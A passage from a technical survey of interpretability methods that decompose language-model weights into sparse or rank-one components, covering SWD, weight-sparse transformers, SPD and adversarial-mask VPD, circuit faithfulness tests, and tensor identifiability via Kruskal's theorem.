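In August 2026, Yan and colleagues applied this constraint to trained language models with a method called Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD). They write activations as row vectors and the factorisation as AB. In column notation, A is V and B is Uᵀ, so the read vectors are the columns of A and the write vectors are the rows of B. SWD looks for the factors that minimise the average of

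‖Wx − UVᵀx‖² subject to ‖U‖₀ + ‖V‖₀ ≤ K

over a sample of the layer's inputs, called calibration activations. If D = W − UVᵀ is the error in the weights, this average equals the trace of DGDᵀ, where G is the average of xxᵀ. The matrix G determines which errors matter. If two input coordinates are uncorrelated and the first is typically ten times as large as the second, an error in a weight that reads the first costs 100 times as much. Setting G to the identity gives the version that uses no data, which minimises the ordinary squared error in the weights.

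The budget K is 1 − s times the number of non-zero entries in W. Most of the GPT-2 experiments use the output matrix of the MLP in layer 8, which maps 3,072 neurons to 768 outputs and has 2.36 million entries. SWD divides it into 768 components. With the settings that Yan and colleagues chose, the average component reads 1,344 neurons and writes to 192 outputs at s = 0.5, and it reads 576 neurons at s = 0.75. A dense component would have 3,840 connections. The sparse components have many fewer, but still far too many for anyone to read through.

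Finding the best sparse factors exactly is NP-hard. SWD uses a heuristic called Double Sparse Factorization, which Boza and Macko published in 2025 as a way to compress networks. It holds one factor fixed while it updates the other, then swaps them. Each update repeats three steps:

1. Solve a regularised least-squares problem for the factor, ignoring the limit on non-zero entries.
2. Keep the largest entries that the budget allows and set the rest to zero. This is called hard thresholding.
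3. Record the gap between the dense and sparse versions, and use it to pull the next least-squares solution towards the sparse one.

Each update has five rounds, and the positions of the non-zero entries can change only in the first two. Yan and colleagues updated both factors 40 times for GPT-2 and eight times for the larger models. A final refit adjusts only the non-zero entries of the write vectors.

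For the GPT-2 matrix, U starts as the identity and V as a pruned copy of the rescaled weights, so each component begins as one row of W and writes to a single output coordinate. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the final components can depend on this starting point, the budget and the calibration data.

### Matching fidelity before counting connections

A circuit is a set of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Circuit sizes from different methods are comparable only if each replacement preserves the model about equally well. Yan and colleagues therefore aimed for replacements whose cross-entropy, the usual measure of next-token prediction error, differed by at most 0.001.

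They compared SWD with two other kinds of replacement. A transcoder is a small network that learns to imitate part of a model using many hidden features, only a few of which are active at a time. VPD, the 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues, learns rank-one components together with a rule for selecting the ones needed for each input. The original VPD did not come close enough in cross-entropy for the circuit comparison, so Yan and colleagues instead used a variant they trained to reproduce the output of the replaced matrix.

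| Replacement for one matrix | GPT-2 Small: tokens used | GPT-2 Small: rise in cross-entropy | Qwen3.5-27B: tokens used | Qwen3.5-27B: rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWD, s = 0.5 | 16,384 | 0.0009 | 2,048 | −0.0004 |
| Narrower transcoder | 2.05 million | 0.0005 | 134 million | 0.0004 |
| Wider transcoder | 2.05 million | 0.0010 | 67 million | 0.0007 |
| VPD variant | 4.19 million | 0.0009 | 200 million | 0.0018 |

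For Qwen3.5-27B, the wider transcoder slightly exceeded the limit, and the VPD variant's cross-entropy was 0.0023 above SWD's, more than twice the limit. For the other models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the cross-entropy of every replacement was within 0.001 of SWD's.

The tasks included choosing a number greater than an earlier one, choosing a pronoun, and identifying which of two people is the indirect object of a sentence. Yan and colleagues measured performance by how much higher the model scored correct answers than wrong ones. They ranked the components by their estimated contribution to this margin. To test whether the top k components were sufficient, they kept those and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. To test whether the top k were necessary, they replaced the activations of the top k instead.

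SWD generally reached the same sufficiency and necessity with fewer connections, in GPT-2 and in the Qwen models. In one GPT-2 test, which set ablated components to zero instead of their averages, SWD at s = 0.75 needed 12,303 connections to keep the full margin on the greater-than task, and the narrower transcoder needed 184,320. The transcoder's circuit contained 48 features with 3,840 connections each, while the SWD total equals about 16 components of average size. The 15-fold difference in connections is roughly a threefold difference in components. This SWD version also fell outside the fidelity match, raising cross-entropy by 0.0083.

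Transcoders normally replace a whole MLP, not just its output matrix. When Yan and colleagues compared the methods on whole MLPs, SWD often needed fewer connections to reach the same necessity, but the transcoder was competitive in several sufficiency tests and in several comparisons that counted components.

### Separating sparsity from factorisation

Any factorisation introduces intermediate numbers v_cᵀx that a researcher can rank and ablate one at a time. This alone might make small circuits possible, with no contribution from sparsity. The two exact dense factorisations from the opening section address this possibility.

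The SVD version keeps all 768 terms. For the other version, Yan and colleagues chose a random orthogonal matrix U and set Vᵀ = UᵀW, so that UVᵀ = UUᵀW = W. They repeated this with ten random matrices. Both versions changed the model's cross-entropy by only a few millionths, which is rounding error, so poor fidelity can't explain their results. The tasks, ranking rule and ablation method were the same as for SWD.

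Both dense versions needed more connections than SWD, partly because their vectors have full length. Every dense component has 3,840 connections, while SWD components average 1,536 at s = 0.5 and 768 at s = 0.75. If all the methods needed the same number of components, the dense versions would still use 2.5 or 5 times as many connections as SWD.

Counting components instead of connections removes this advantage. By this count, the dense versions were competitive on the indirect-object task, and also on a Python documentation task when the required necessity was low. SWD needed fewer components in most other cases. Its objective does not refer to the tasks, so it does not reward using few components for them. The lower component count is therefore better evidence that sparse factors separate this layer's computations in a useful way than the lower connection count is. On the indirect-object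 task, where the component counts were similar, SWD used fewer connections mostly because each component had fewer of them.

However, SWD at these settings used calibration activations, while the dense factorisations used only the weights, so sparsity isn't the only difference between them. A dense factorisation fitted to the same activations would separate the effect of sparsity from that of data. SWD without data also gives usable circuits. At s = 0.375, three components preserved 96% of the margin on the documentation task, and 256 preserved 99% on the greater-than task. But Yan and colleagues compared these circuits with transcoders, not with the dense factorisations.

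The controls also leave out the simplest sparse factorisation, which uses the neurons themselves:

W = Σ_i w_i e_iᵀ,

where w_i is column i of W and e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This is exact and needs no fitting. Each component reads one neuron and has at most 769 connections, half the SWD average at s = 0.5, although there are 3,072 components instead of 768. It is a serious competitor, because Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. Their result concerns activations. If neurons did as well as SWD components on the circuit tests, the controls would show only that SVD terms and random mixtures are poor units, not that a learned sparse factorisation is better than the network's own.

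### What individual components do

Yan and colleagues also looked at what some components respond to. They ranked 9,208 components from the MLP output matrices of all 12 layers by their contribution to the greater-than task, and displayed the top two from each of layers 6, 8 and 10. For each one, they collected the 20 places in a 2,048-token sample of Wikipedia text where its activation was largest, and a language model, GPT-5.5, summarised the pattern. Four of the six seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, one to punctuation and one to species names.

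The labels fit the task, and the components were chosen without using the sample text. But the sample is only 2,048 tokens, or a few pages, and many of the excerpts come from descriptions of lobsters, full of lengths, dates and Latin names. A component with no special connection to numbers could easily have numbers among its top 20 contexts. Yan and colleagues don't report how often randomly chosen components or SVD terms would receive such labels, but they do list the third-ranked component in each of the three layers, which GPT-5.5 labelled "mixed lexical", "event/time" and "numeric/year".

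They tested another component by editing the model. For the prompt "The opposite of up is", they added a rank-one matrix to the original weights, using the component's read vector and a write direction that favours "down" over "left". At the strongest setting, the margin between the two words rose by 0.22, from 3.26, and predictions on seven unrelated prompts barely changed. For a similar change in the margin, the edit had fewer side effects than a standard fine-tuning method. It also worked better than an edit based on a randomly chosen component. But a dense read vector, copied from the layer's input on that prompt, worked best, so a local edit doesn't require a sparse read vector. The component was found by searching eight prompts for a suitable example.

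The attention example shows a much larger effect. In layer 9, head 3, removing one query component while the model processed "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked" moved most of the attention to the first word. The largest change in any attention probability was 0.775. Yan and colleagues chose this case as the clearest from 2,160 combinations of prompts, heads and pairs of components, so it does not show how large the effect typically is.

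The last analysis tested whether components act independently. In the layer-8 output matrix, the contributions of different components were almost uncorrelated, with correlations below 0.005 for 95% of pairs. Components of the MLP's input matrix interact more because their contributions are summed before the nonlinear function, so removing two together can have a different effect from the sum of removing each alone. The difference had a median of about 9% of the two components' separate effects and reached 22%, so describing each component separately gives a less complete account of input matrices than of output matrices.

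### Replacing every matrix

Errors accumulate when SWD replaces all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small. When the replacements had about 32% as many non-zero entries as the original matrices, the model's cross-entropy was 3.90. Yan and colleagues then trained the non-zero entries on 16.4 million tokens, keeping every zero fixed, and cross-entropy fell to 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch, with almost the same number of non-zero weights, reached 3.45 after 2.88 billion tokens.

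The two token counts aren't directly comparable, because SWD starts from an already trained model. The final training step also weakens the claim that the result explains GPT-2, because it minimised the error in predicting text, not the difference from the original model. The result could therefore predict text as well as GPT-2 but in a different way.

The two models needed similar numbers of connections on the greater-than and pronoun tasks. On the documentation and indirect-object tasks, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuits hardly lowered the margin and sometimes raised it. In that comparison, the sparse-trained model's circuits could include only MLP neurons, which may have excluded important attention steps. Yan and colleagues also evaluated that model about 58% of the way through its planned training, and it was much less sparse than the models for which researchers have reported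 interpretable circuits.

### Sparsity imposed during training

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe those models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the fraction of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations non-zero wherever a layer reads from or writes to the model's main vector.

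For 20 simple tasks, the researchers learned which neurons and channels they could freeze at their average values without losing performance. The remaining circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many non-zero weights as those from a dense model with similar overall accuracy. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant made it more accurate and its circuits smaller.

Gao and colleagues claim "an unprecedented level of human understandability". To support this, they worked through three circuits by hand, at about a day each, for tasks they chose because they looked simple. One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's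 value to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections, out of 41 that link its four main parts to the rest of the model.

A circuit for closing nested lists provides stronger evidence. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a second head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that an unmatched bracket in a comment would cause mistakes, and that a very long list would too, by diluting the average. Both predictions were correct for the full model, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

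Even in these models, some neurons and channels take part in several unrelated computations, especially in harder tasks. Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Their estimate of 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, given earlier, covers both training and running the models. They don't expect sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the "quote type" channel in one of these sparse models made the dense model much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second example.

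#### Are the small circuits faithful?

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was mixed. But the pruning step could find circuits for behaviour that the model didn't have. When the task was to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, about 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about ten.

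Another test used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model assigned an average probability of 0.81 to the right pronoun, but many of the 77 pruning runs that met the target produced circuits that almost always chose the wrong one.

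Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training itself. Drori also ablated nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. SWD's circuit test is less prone to this problem because it ranks components once instead of searching for the best-performing combination. But it still replaces hundreds of components at once, and their errors could cancel.

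*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* studies single weights without pruning the model for a task. Its pipeline ablates one weight at a time and has a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovers at most 25%. On new text, 15% of the sampled non-zero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues had rules that reliably passed. The figure was 9.6% for a sparse model from Drori, 1.5% for its dense counterpart and 0.4% for another dense model.

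In one case, a neuron that responds to numbers had nine non-zero input weights, and different weights mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits. Sparse training helps on this measure, but most non-zero weights still had no rule that passed, and the rules describe when a weight matters without explaining what it computes.

### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

The main objection to counting zeros is that the number of zeros can change while the network's function stays the same. Consider the residual stream, the running vector x to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Let R be any orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation. Replace every matrix W_out that writes to the stream with RW_out, and every matrix W_in that reads from it with W_inRᵀ. The stream now carries Rx, and a layer that reads it computes

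W_inRᵀRx = W_inx,

exactly as before. A model's normalisation steps don't prevent this, because one can first move their coordinate-specific parts into the neighbouring weights.

A read vector v changes to Rv. Suppose the stream has four dimensions and R is

½ × [[1, 1, 1, 1], [1, 1, −1, −1], [1, −1, 1, −1], [1, −1, −1, 1]].

The read vector (1, 0, 0, 0) then becomes (½, ½, ½, ½), so a component that read one input now reads four. Conversely, (½, ½, ½, ½) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). Each component measures the same property of the text in both versions, so the number of inputs it reads isn't a fact about the computation.

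MLP neurons don't have this freedom, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotated network computes a different function. In general, the only changes that preserve the function are reordering the neurons or, with a ReLU, rescaling them by positive numbers.

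The objection therefore applies more to some parts of an SWD component than to others. In the GPT-2 output matrix, the read vectors refer to neurons and the write vectors to the residual stream. At s = 0.5, seven-eighths of an average component's connections are on the neuron side, where a zero has a clear meaning. The reverse is true of the MLP's input matrix, whose components read from the residual stream. The objection applies even more strongly to a query component in an attention head, because it reads from the stream and writes to coordinates inside the head that one can also change freely.

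In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao proposes treating the neurons and residual channels of a model trained with sparse weights as its features. This is a good choice because the model had to learn under a limit on non-zero weights in those coordinates, and almost any rotation would break the limit. The models of Gao and colleagues also keep only the largest activations, which is a nonlinear operation on each coordinate, so a rotation would generally change what the model computes. One channel holds the nesting depth of a list, which suggests that individual coordinates can acquire a meaning.

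The case is weaker for an ordinary dense model, but common training algorithms such as Adam scale the update to each weight separately, so they can favour some axes even when the final function doesn't depend on the choice of axes. However, a better choice of axes wouldn't necessarily produce sparse connections. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, "interference weights" link unrelated features that share a low-dimensional residual stream. A rotation can't remove this interference when there are more features than dimensions.

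An experiment could determine whether the existing axes of GPT-2's residual stream are special. One could rotate the stream at random, run SWD again with the same budget, and compare the fidelity and the number of components each task needs. If the original coordinates did no better than the rotated ones, sparsity on the residual side would have no basis in the trained model. Yan and colleagues don't report such a test.

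## Sparse use: few components needed for any one input

Rotating the residual stream changes how many zeros a component has, but not how much removing the component affects the network's output. A constraint based on removing components therefore avoids the main objection to sparse connections, but it requires data.

Data can also distinguish between factorisations that the weights alone can't. In the earlier example with planted mechanisms at 0 and 45 degrees, suitable inputs each needed only one planted component, but both SVD components.

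APD used gradients to estimate which components an input needs. In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced this estimate with a direct test. Their method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), turns components down by random amounts and measures how much the output changes.

### Causal importance and random masks

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one components, each with the causal importance g_c(x) introduced earlier. It draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 and multiplies the component by the mask

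m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c.

The mask m_c lies between g_c(x) and 1. A component with importance 1 stays at full strength, one with importance 0.95 loses at most 5%, and one with importance 0 can be anywhere from absent to fully present. The masked matrix is W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ. If the importances are right, the network gives the same output with W′ as with W, whatever the random numbers are.

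Measuring importance directly would take far too many runs, so SPD trains a very small network for each component to predict it from v_cᵀx. It trains the predictors and the components together on a weighted sum of four terms. Here f(x|W) is the network's output with weights W, and D measures the difference between two outputs:

- Faithfulness is (1/N) Σ_l ‖W_l − Σ_c u_{c,l} v_{c,l}ᵀ‖², where l runs over the matrices and N is the total number of weights. It makes the components add up to the original network.
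- Stochastic reconstruction is (1/S) Σ_s D(f(x|W′_s), f(x|W)), an average over S random draws of all the masks. One draw per training step was enough.
- Layerwise reconstruction is (1/LS) Σ_l Σ_s D(f(x|W′_{l,s}), f(x|W)), where W′_{l,s} has masks in matrix l only and L is the number of matrices. It gives a less noisy training signal.
- Importance minimality is Σ_l Σ_c |g_{c,l}(x)|ᵖ, with p > 0.

The last term is needed because the predictors could otherwise reconstruct the output perfectly by setting every importance to 1. With this term, a component should receive a high importance only if turning it down would damage the output.

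This penalty doesn't act on the size of the components, so it avoids the shrinkage that affected APD. It also works with p above 1, which would be a poor choice for a sparse autoencoder because the autoencoder could lower the penalty by spreading one activation over several dictionary entries. If SPD splits a necessary component in two, the penalty doubles, because both halves are still necessary and have an importance near 1.

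### What SPD recovered in toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 components for the toy network with five features in two dimensions. Five of them matched the planted mechanisms and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The recovered directions had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the true ones, both in this network and in the network with 40 features in ten dimensions, and their lengths were correct to within about 1%.

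SPD also passed the test with an inserted identity matrix, which APD failed. It used two components for the 2 × 2 identity and ten for the 10 × 10 identity, and left the rest unused.

The network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons is harder to judge, because SPD had only 100 components available in the matrix that feeds the neurons. It found one for each function and could not have found more. But in versions with the neurons spread over two and three layers, SPD had 400 and 500 components available per matrix and again found one for each function.

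In the matrix that reads from the neurons, SPD found 50 pieces that were active together on every input, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single mechanism of rank 50. APD had split the same matrix into about 100 components, one for each function. Bushnaq and colleagues believe SPD is right and APD went wrong because it had to use a fixed number of components at a time. However, they were unsure of the correct answer beforehand, so this part of the network has no planted mechanism against which to check the two results.

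The strength of the importance penalty also affected the decomposition. When they set it too high, SPD split this matrix into roughly one component per function, much as APD had. They reject that result because the importances fell far below 1 and the reconstruction error rose. When they set the penalty too low, several components in the other matrix became active for the same function. Varying the penalty is a useful test of sparse use because it changes the strength of that constraint while every component still has rank one.

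SPD needed less tuning than APD, but its results on the deeper networks still depended on the random starting point.

### Small transformers and two facts in GPT-2

SPD's original predictors take input from only one position at a time, which is a problem for text. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", a predictor may have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second is probably more relevant to what follows "manager". *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025) adds a small attention layer so that the predictors can use context.

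Christensen and Riggs tested this version on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. A marker token appeared twice in each sequence, and the model had to repeat the token that followed the marker's first appearance. In the known solution, the token after the first marker first attends back to the marker, and then the second marker attends back to that token and copies it.

SPD found this circuit, using one component in each query and key matrix and in the first layer's value matrix, almost always at the expected positions. The second layer's value matrix needed 11 components, with about five active at a time. That matrix has to convey which of 128 tokens to copy, and Christensen and Riggs think this requires more than one dimension. Deleting SVD terms one by one gave a larger decomposition for the same output quality, but that baseline had to keep the same terms for every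 input.

The decomposed model's predictions were almost identical to the original's. Its attention patterns matched closely in the second layer (a KL divergence of 0.002) but much less closely in the first (0.385). The training loss used only the prediction at the last position, so the mismatch may be at positions that don't affect that prediction.

Christensen and Riggs then decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active components. In the first MLP, two were active only for parts of Bryant's name and one only for "Woods". To test them, they edited the original weights:

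W ← W − (ûᵀWv̂)ûv̂ᵀ,

where û and v̂ are a component's write and read vectors scaled to length one. This removes whatever the matrix writes along û in response to v̂. The edits greatly reduced the probability of the right sport for the athlete concerned and had much less effect on the other example. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

Christensen and Riggs suggest they may have found where GPT-2 stores these facts. But the components are in the first MLP and respond to names, so they might help the model recognise the person instead of storing the sport. Checking other facts about the same two athletes would help distinguish these explanations.

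Fitting the decomposition to two sentences also allows shortcuts, because most of GPT-2 is irrelevant to those sentences. For example, training can produce a last-layer component that directly outputs "golf" and mark nearly everything else as unnecessary. Christensen and Riggs often saw the last layer keep many active components while the other layers became very sparse. They made such shortcuts harder by replacing a random subset of the layers at a time and leaving the original weights in the rest.

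### Why every combination of removals matters

A decomposition can add up to the right weights, use few components for each input, and still be spurious. For example, the weight matrix could be the 2 × 2 identity I, with ten inputs x₁ to x₁₀ of length one whose directions are 18 degrees apart. If each input x_i has its own component x_i x_iᵀ, that component alone maps x_i to itself. These ten components add up to 5I, so adding −4I (as two rank-one components) brings the total to I.

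The new decomposition needs only one component for each input if we remove all the others together. The ordinary decomposition into two components needs both for most inputs. The new decomposition is therefore better when measured by the number of active components, even though it only lists the inputs.

The decomposition fails if we remove only some of the unused components. For the input x₁, the nine components belonging to other inputs add 4x₁ to the output, which the −4I pieces cancel, so removing only those pieces makes the output 5x₁. Mechanistic faithfulness, as Bushnaq and colleagues define it, therefore requires every set that includes the important components to give the right output. Under this requirement, if one set of components explains the output for x₁ and another explains the output for x₂, the two sets together should still work for both inputs.

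Random masks test this requirement, but they rarely produce the worst combination. Suppose 100 unused components each add 0.04 to an output and another 100 each subtract 0.04. With independent random masks, the typical error is about 0.16. Keeping all the positive components and removing all the negative ones gives an error of 4.

### Adversarial masks and a penalty on frequency

Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues at the company Goodfire released in April 2026, searches for such combinations during training. Its loss is

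β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder.

The adversarial term measures the same change in output as the stochastic term, but uses masks optimized by gradient ascent to make that change as large as possible. Each mask must still lie between the component's importance and 1. The importance term averages Σ_c g_cᵖ over the tokens in a batch.

VPD no longer relies on training alone to make the components add up to W. It defines a remainder,

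Δ = W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ,

so the total is always exact. The remainder's importance is always zero, which means that the network should work with any part of it removed. Because its rank can be high, it could hide complicated computations, and the last term keeps it small by penalising the average of its squared entries.

The frequency term deals with a weakness of rank one. Two mechanisms used on different inputs can sometimes share a rank-one component, and the importance term gives no reason to separate them. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a component took part in two unrelated computations depending on whether v_cᵀx was positive or negative. For a batch of T tokens, the new term is

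(1/T) Σ_t Σ_c g_c(t)ᵖ log₂(1 + Σ_s g_c(s)ᵖ),

where s also runs over the tokens. Suppose each mechanism is necessary on 100 tokens, with no overlap. Before dividing by T, the importance penalty is 200 whether or not they share a component. The frequency penalty is 200 log₂201 ≈ 1,530 for a shared component and 200 log₂101 ≈ 1,332 for two separate ones, so it favours the split.

A single transformer now predicts all the importances from the activations entering every decomposed matrix, including activations at later tokens. One of the larger components formed by clustering responds to opening angle brackets and includes pieces from the value matrices of two layers. Clustering compares importances only at the same token, so it can fail to group a query component and a key component that work together on different tokens.

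### Sparse use in a language model

In the main experiment, VPD decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of the four-layer language model. It had 38,912 components available and used about 10,000. On average, each token needed 205 components, or 2.1% of those in use.

Replacing the original weights with the components raised the model's cross-entropy by an amount that depended on the masks. The last column compares each version with the original model at an earlier point in training, when the original had the same cross-entropy. None of the decomposed versions includes the remainder.

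| Weights | Cross-entropy | Equivalent share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

If the unused components had no effect, the versions with random masks and with only the important components would perform equally well. The 205 components therefore describe a noticeably weaker model than the original.

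Bushnaq and colleagues compared the MLP part of the decomposition with transcoders, the replacement networks described earlier. At the same level of sparsity, VPD raised cross-entropy less, whether they measured sparsity by active components per matrix, active components per MLP or active parameters. But VPD was trained on the model's final output, while these transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When the training objectives matched, VPD was no longer consistently better, although it was less sensitive to being evaluated on an objective it wasn't trained on.

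In a test of interpretability, a language model was given several text examples on which a component was important and one on which it wasn't, and had to pick the odd one out. VPD's components scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. The comparison ignored importances below 0.1, and VPD's scores were much lower without this cutoff.

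These scores depend on the importance predictor as well as on the components. For example, one query component has a large v_cᵀx for most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only after words such as "it" and "there". This narrower pattern comes from the predictor, which uses the whole context to estimate whether the component affects the output. A score based on importance can therefore be high even when the read vector alone responds to more inputs.

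### What the ablation rule contributes

Larger transcoders tend to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, a problem called feature splitting. Transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 entries both used nearly all of them. By contrast, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 components (by a stricter count than before) whether it had half or four times as many available as in the main experiment. Its sparsity and reconstruction error also stayed about the same.

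Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to the rule that unused components must be removable in any combination, which excludes lists of special cases like the ten-component example. Their explanation is plausible, but this experiment varied the number of components, not the rule. They report the same pattern in every model they decomposed with SPD, so random masks may be enough to prevent splitting.

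Bushnaq and colleagues tested the rule more directly on individual predictions. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They kept the components fixed and learned new importances for this prediction alone, with and without the requirement to withstand other masks.

| Masks used to find the circuit | Components | Probability of "her" with only the circuit | Probability under adversarial masks |
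|---|---|---|---|
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| Only the importances themselves | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |

The six-component circuit is easy to read. One path carries the femaleness of "princess" to the next token, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. But the circuit predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does, because it leaves out everything that supports other words. Random masks alone gave a 14-component circuit that did equally poorly under adversarial masks.

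The penalty on importance was 11 times as strong for the smaller circuit, which may explain part of the difference between 150 and 6 components. In a second example, where the model had to close the angle bracket in "< u , v >", the penalties differed only by a factor of two, but the circuits still had 158 and 14 components.

The bracket example also gives evidence that doesn't depend on adversarial masks. Removing the output components of the second attention layer from the full model lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the 158-component circuit, with everything outside the circuit switched off, left the probability near 1. Running the circuit alone therefore hid a step that the full model needs. Drori's results on weight-sparse transformers suggested a similar problem with pruning.

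Even VPD's full decomposition fails under a thorough search for harmful masks. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant components can still change the output completely.

Complete robustness may not be the right goal, though. In a network with superposition, unused components still produce a little interference, and a search can select components whose interference pushes the output in the same direction. Ruling this out could force a decomposition to mark many irrelevant components as important. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest judging it by the removals researchers are likely to make in practice. The number of components in a circuit is therefore partly a matter of choice.

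### What rank one contributes

The analysis of attention depends on each component having one read vector and one write vector. Suppose a token with the vector x looks at a token with the vector y, at distance d. Substituting the components of the query and key matrices into one head's score gives, up to a constant factor,

Σ_{c,k} (v_cᵀx)(u_cᵀR_d u_k)(v_kᵀy),

where c runs over the query components, k over the key components, and the write vectors include only the entries belonging to that head. Each term multiplies what a query component reads, what a key component reads, and a number that depends only on the weights and the distance.

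In the second layer, one pair of components makes several of the six heads attend strongly to recent tokens. Both components are important on more than 96% of tokens, so this finding has little to do with sparse use. Removing the query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query components made no noticeable difference. These results are better evidence that heads share a computation than the components' weights alone, because VPD decomposes the heads together and doesn't penalise a component for using several of them. Other computations are more local. For example, the component for "it is" and "there is" acts mainly in one head and less in another.

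Bushnaq and colleagues also hand-edited a component in the third layer's MLP that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its write vector with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would predict a surprised face instead. They compared this edit with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a trained low-rank matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the hand edit on nearby text but larger ones on other text. With 947, its side effects were smaller on both. The comparison doesn't show what LoRA could do without VPD, because they used the component's importance to choose the training examples. They also chose the task because a few components seemed to deal only with emoticons.

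No experiment in these papers isolates the effect of the rank-one constraint by allowing higher-rank components while keeping the other terms the same. APD allowed higher-rank components, but it also measured importance differently and used a fixed number of components at a time.

Restricting pieces to rank one also makes the ablation rule stricter. If a mechanism needs two dimensions, VPD represents it with two pieces, and the search for harmful masks can remove one while keeping the other. With a single rank-two piece, the search could only scale both dimensions down together. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this matters in practice, but suggest that future methods could group the pieces during training instead of afterwards.

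## Whether different constraints and training runs recover the same features

VPD starts from random read and write vectors, so two runs on the same network can end with different components. If both runs find the same components, those components probably reflect the network more than the starting point. The theoretical side of this question is whether the components are identifiable, meaning that the matrix and the constraints together determine them, apart from harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix, non-negativity makes the two components identifiable, while a limit of two on the total rank does not.

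### Kruskal's theorem

A limit on rank never makes the components of a matrix identifiable when there are two or more of them, but it can do so for arrays with three indices, such as the tensor of a bilinear layer. *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (Rhodes, 2009) contrasts the two cases and traces the result for three-index arrays to a theorem that Kruskal proved in 1977.

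Suppose a three-way array is a sum of R components, and component r is the product of three vectors a_r, b_r and c_r:

T(i,j,k) = Σ_r a_r(i) b_r(j) c_r(k).

The theorem uses the k-rank of each set of vectors, which is the largest number k such that every choice of k vectors from the set is linearly independent. Ordinary rank requires only that some choice of k vectors is. The vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) have rank two but k-rank one, because the first two are parallel. The five vectors that point to the corners of a pentagon have k-rank two. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) gives a condition equivalent to

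k_a + k_b + k_c ≥ 2R + 2.

If it holds, T has no other decomposition into R or fewer components, apart from reordering and rescaling.

To see what the third index adds, think of T as a stack of matrices that share their read and write vectors but use them at different strengths. In the earlier example, with planted mechanisms along a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1)/√2, the single matrix W₁ = aaᵀ + bbᵀ wasn't enough to find them. Now add a second matrix in which the first mechanism is twice as strong, W₂ = 2aaᵀ + bbᵀ. Then

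W₂W₁⁻¹ = [[2.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] × [[1, −1], [−1, 3]] = [[2, −1], [0, 1]].

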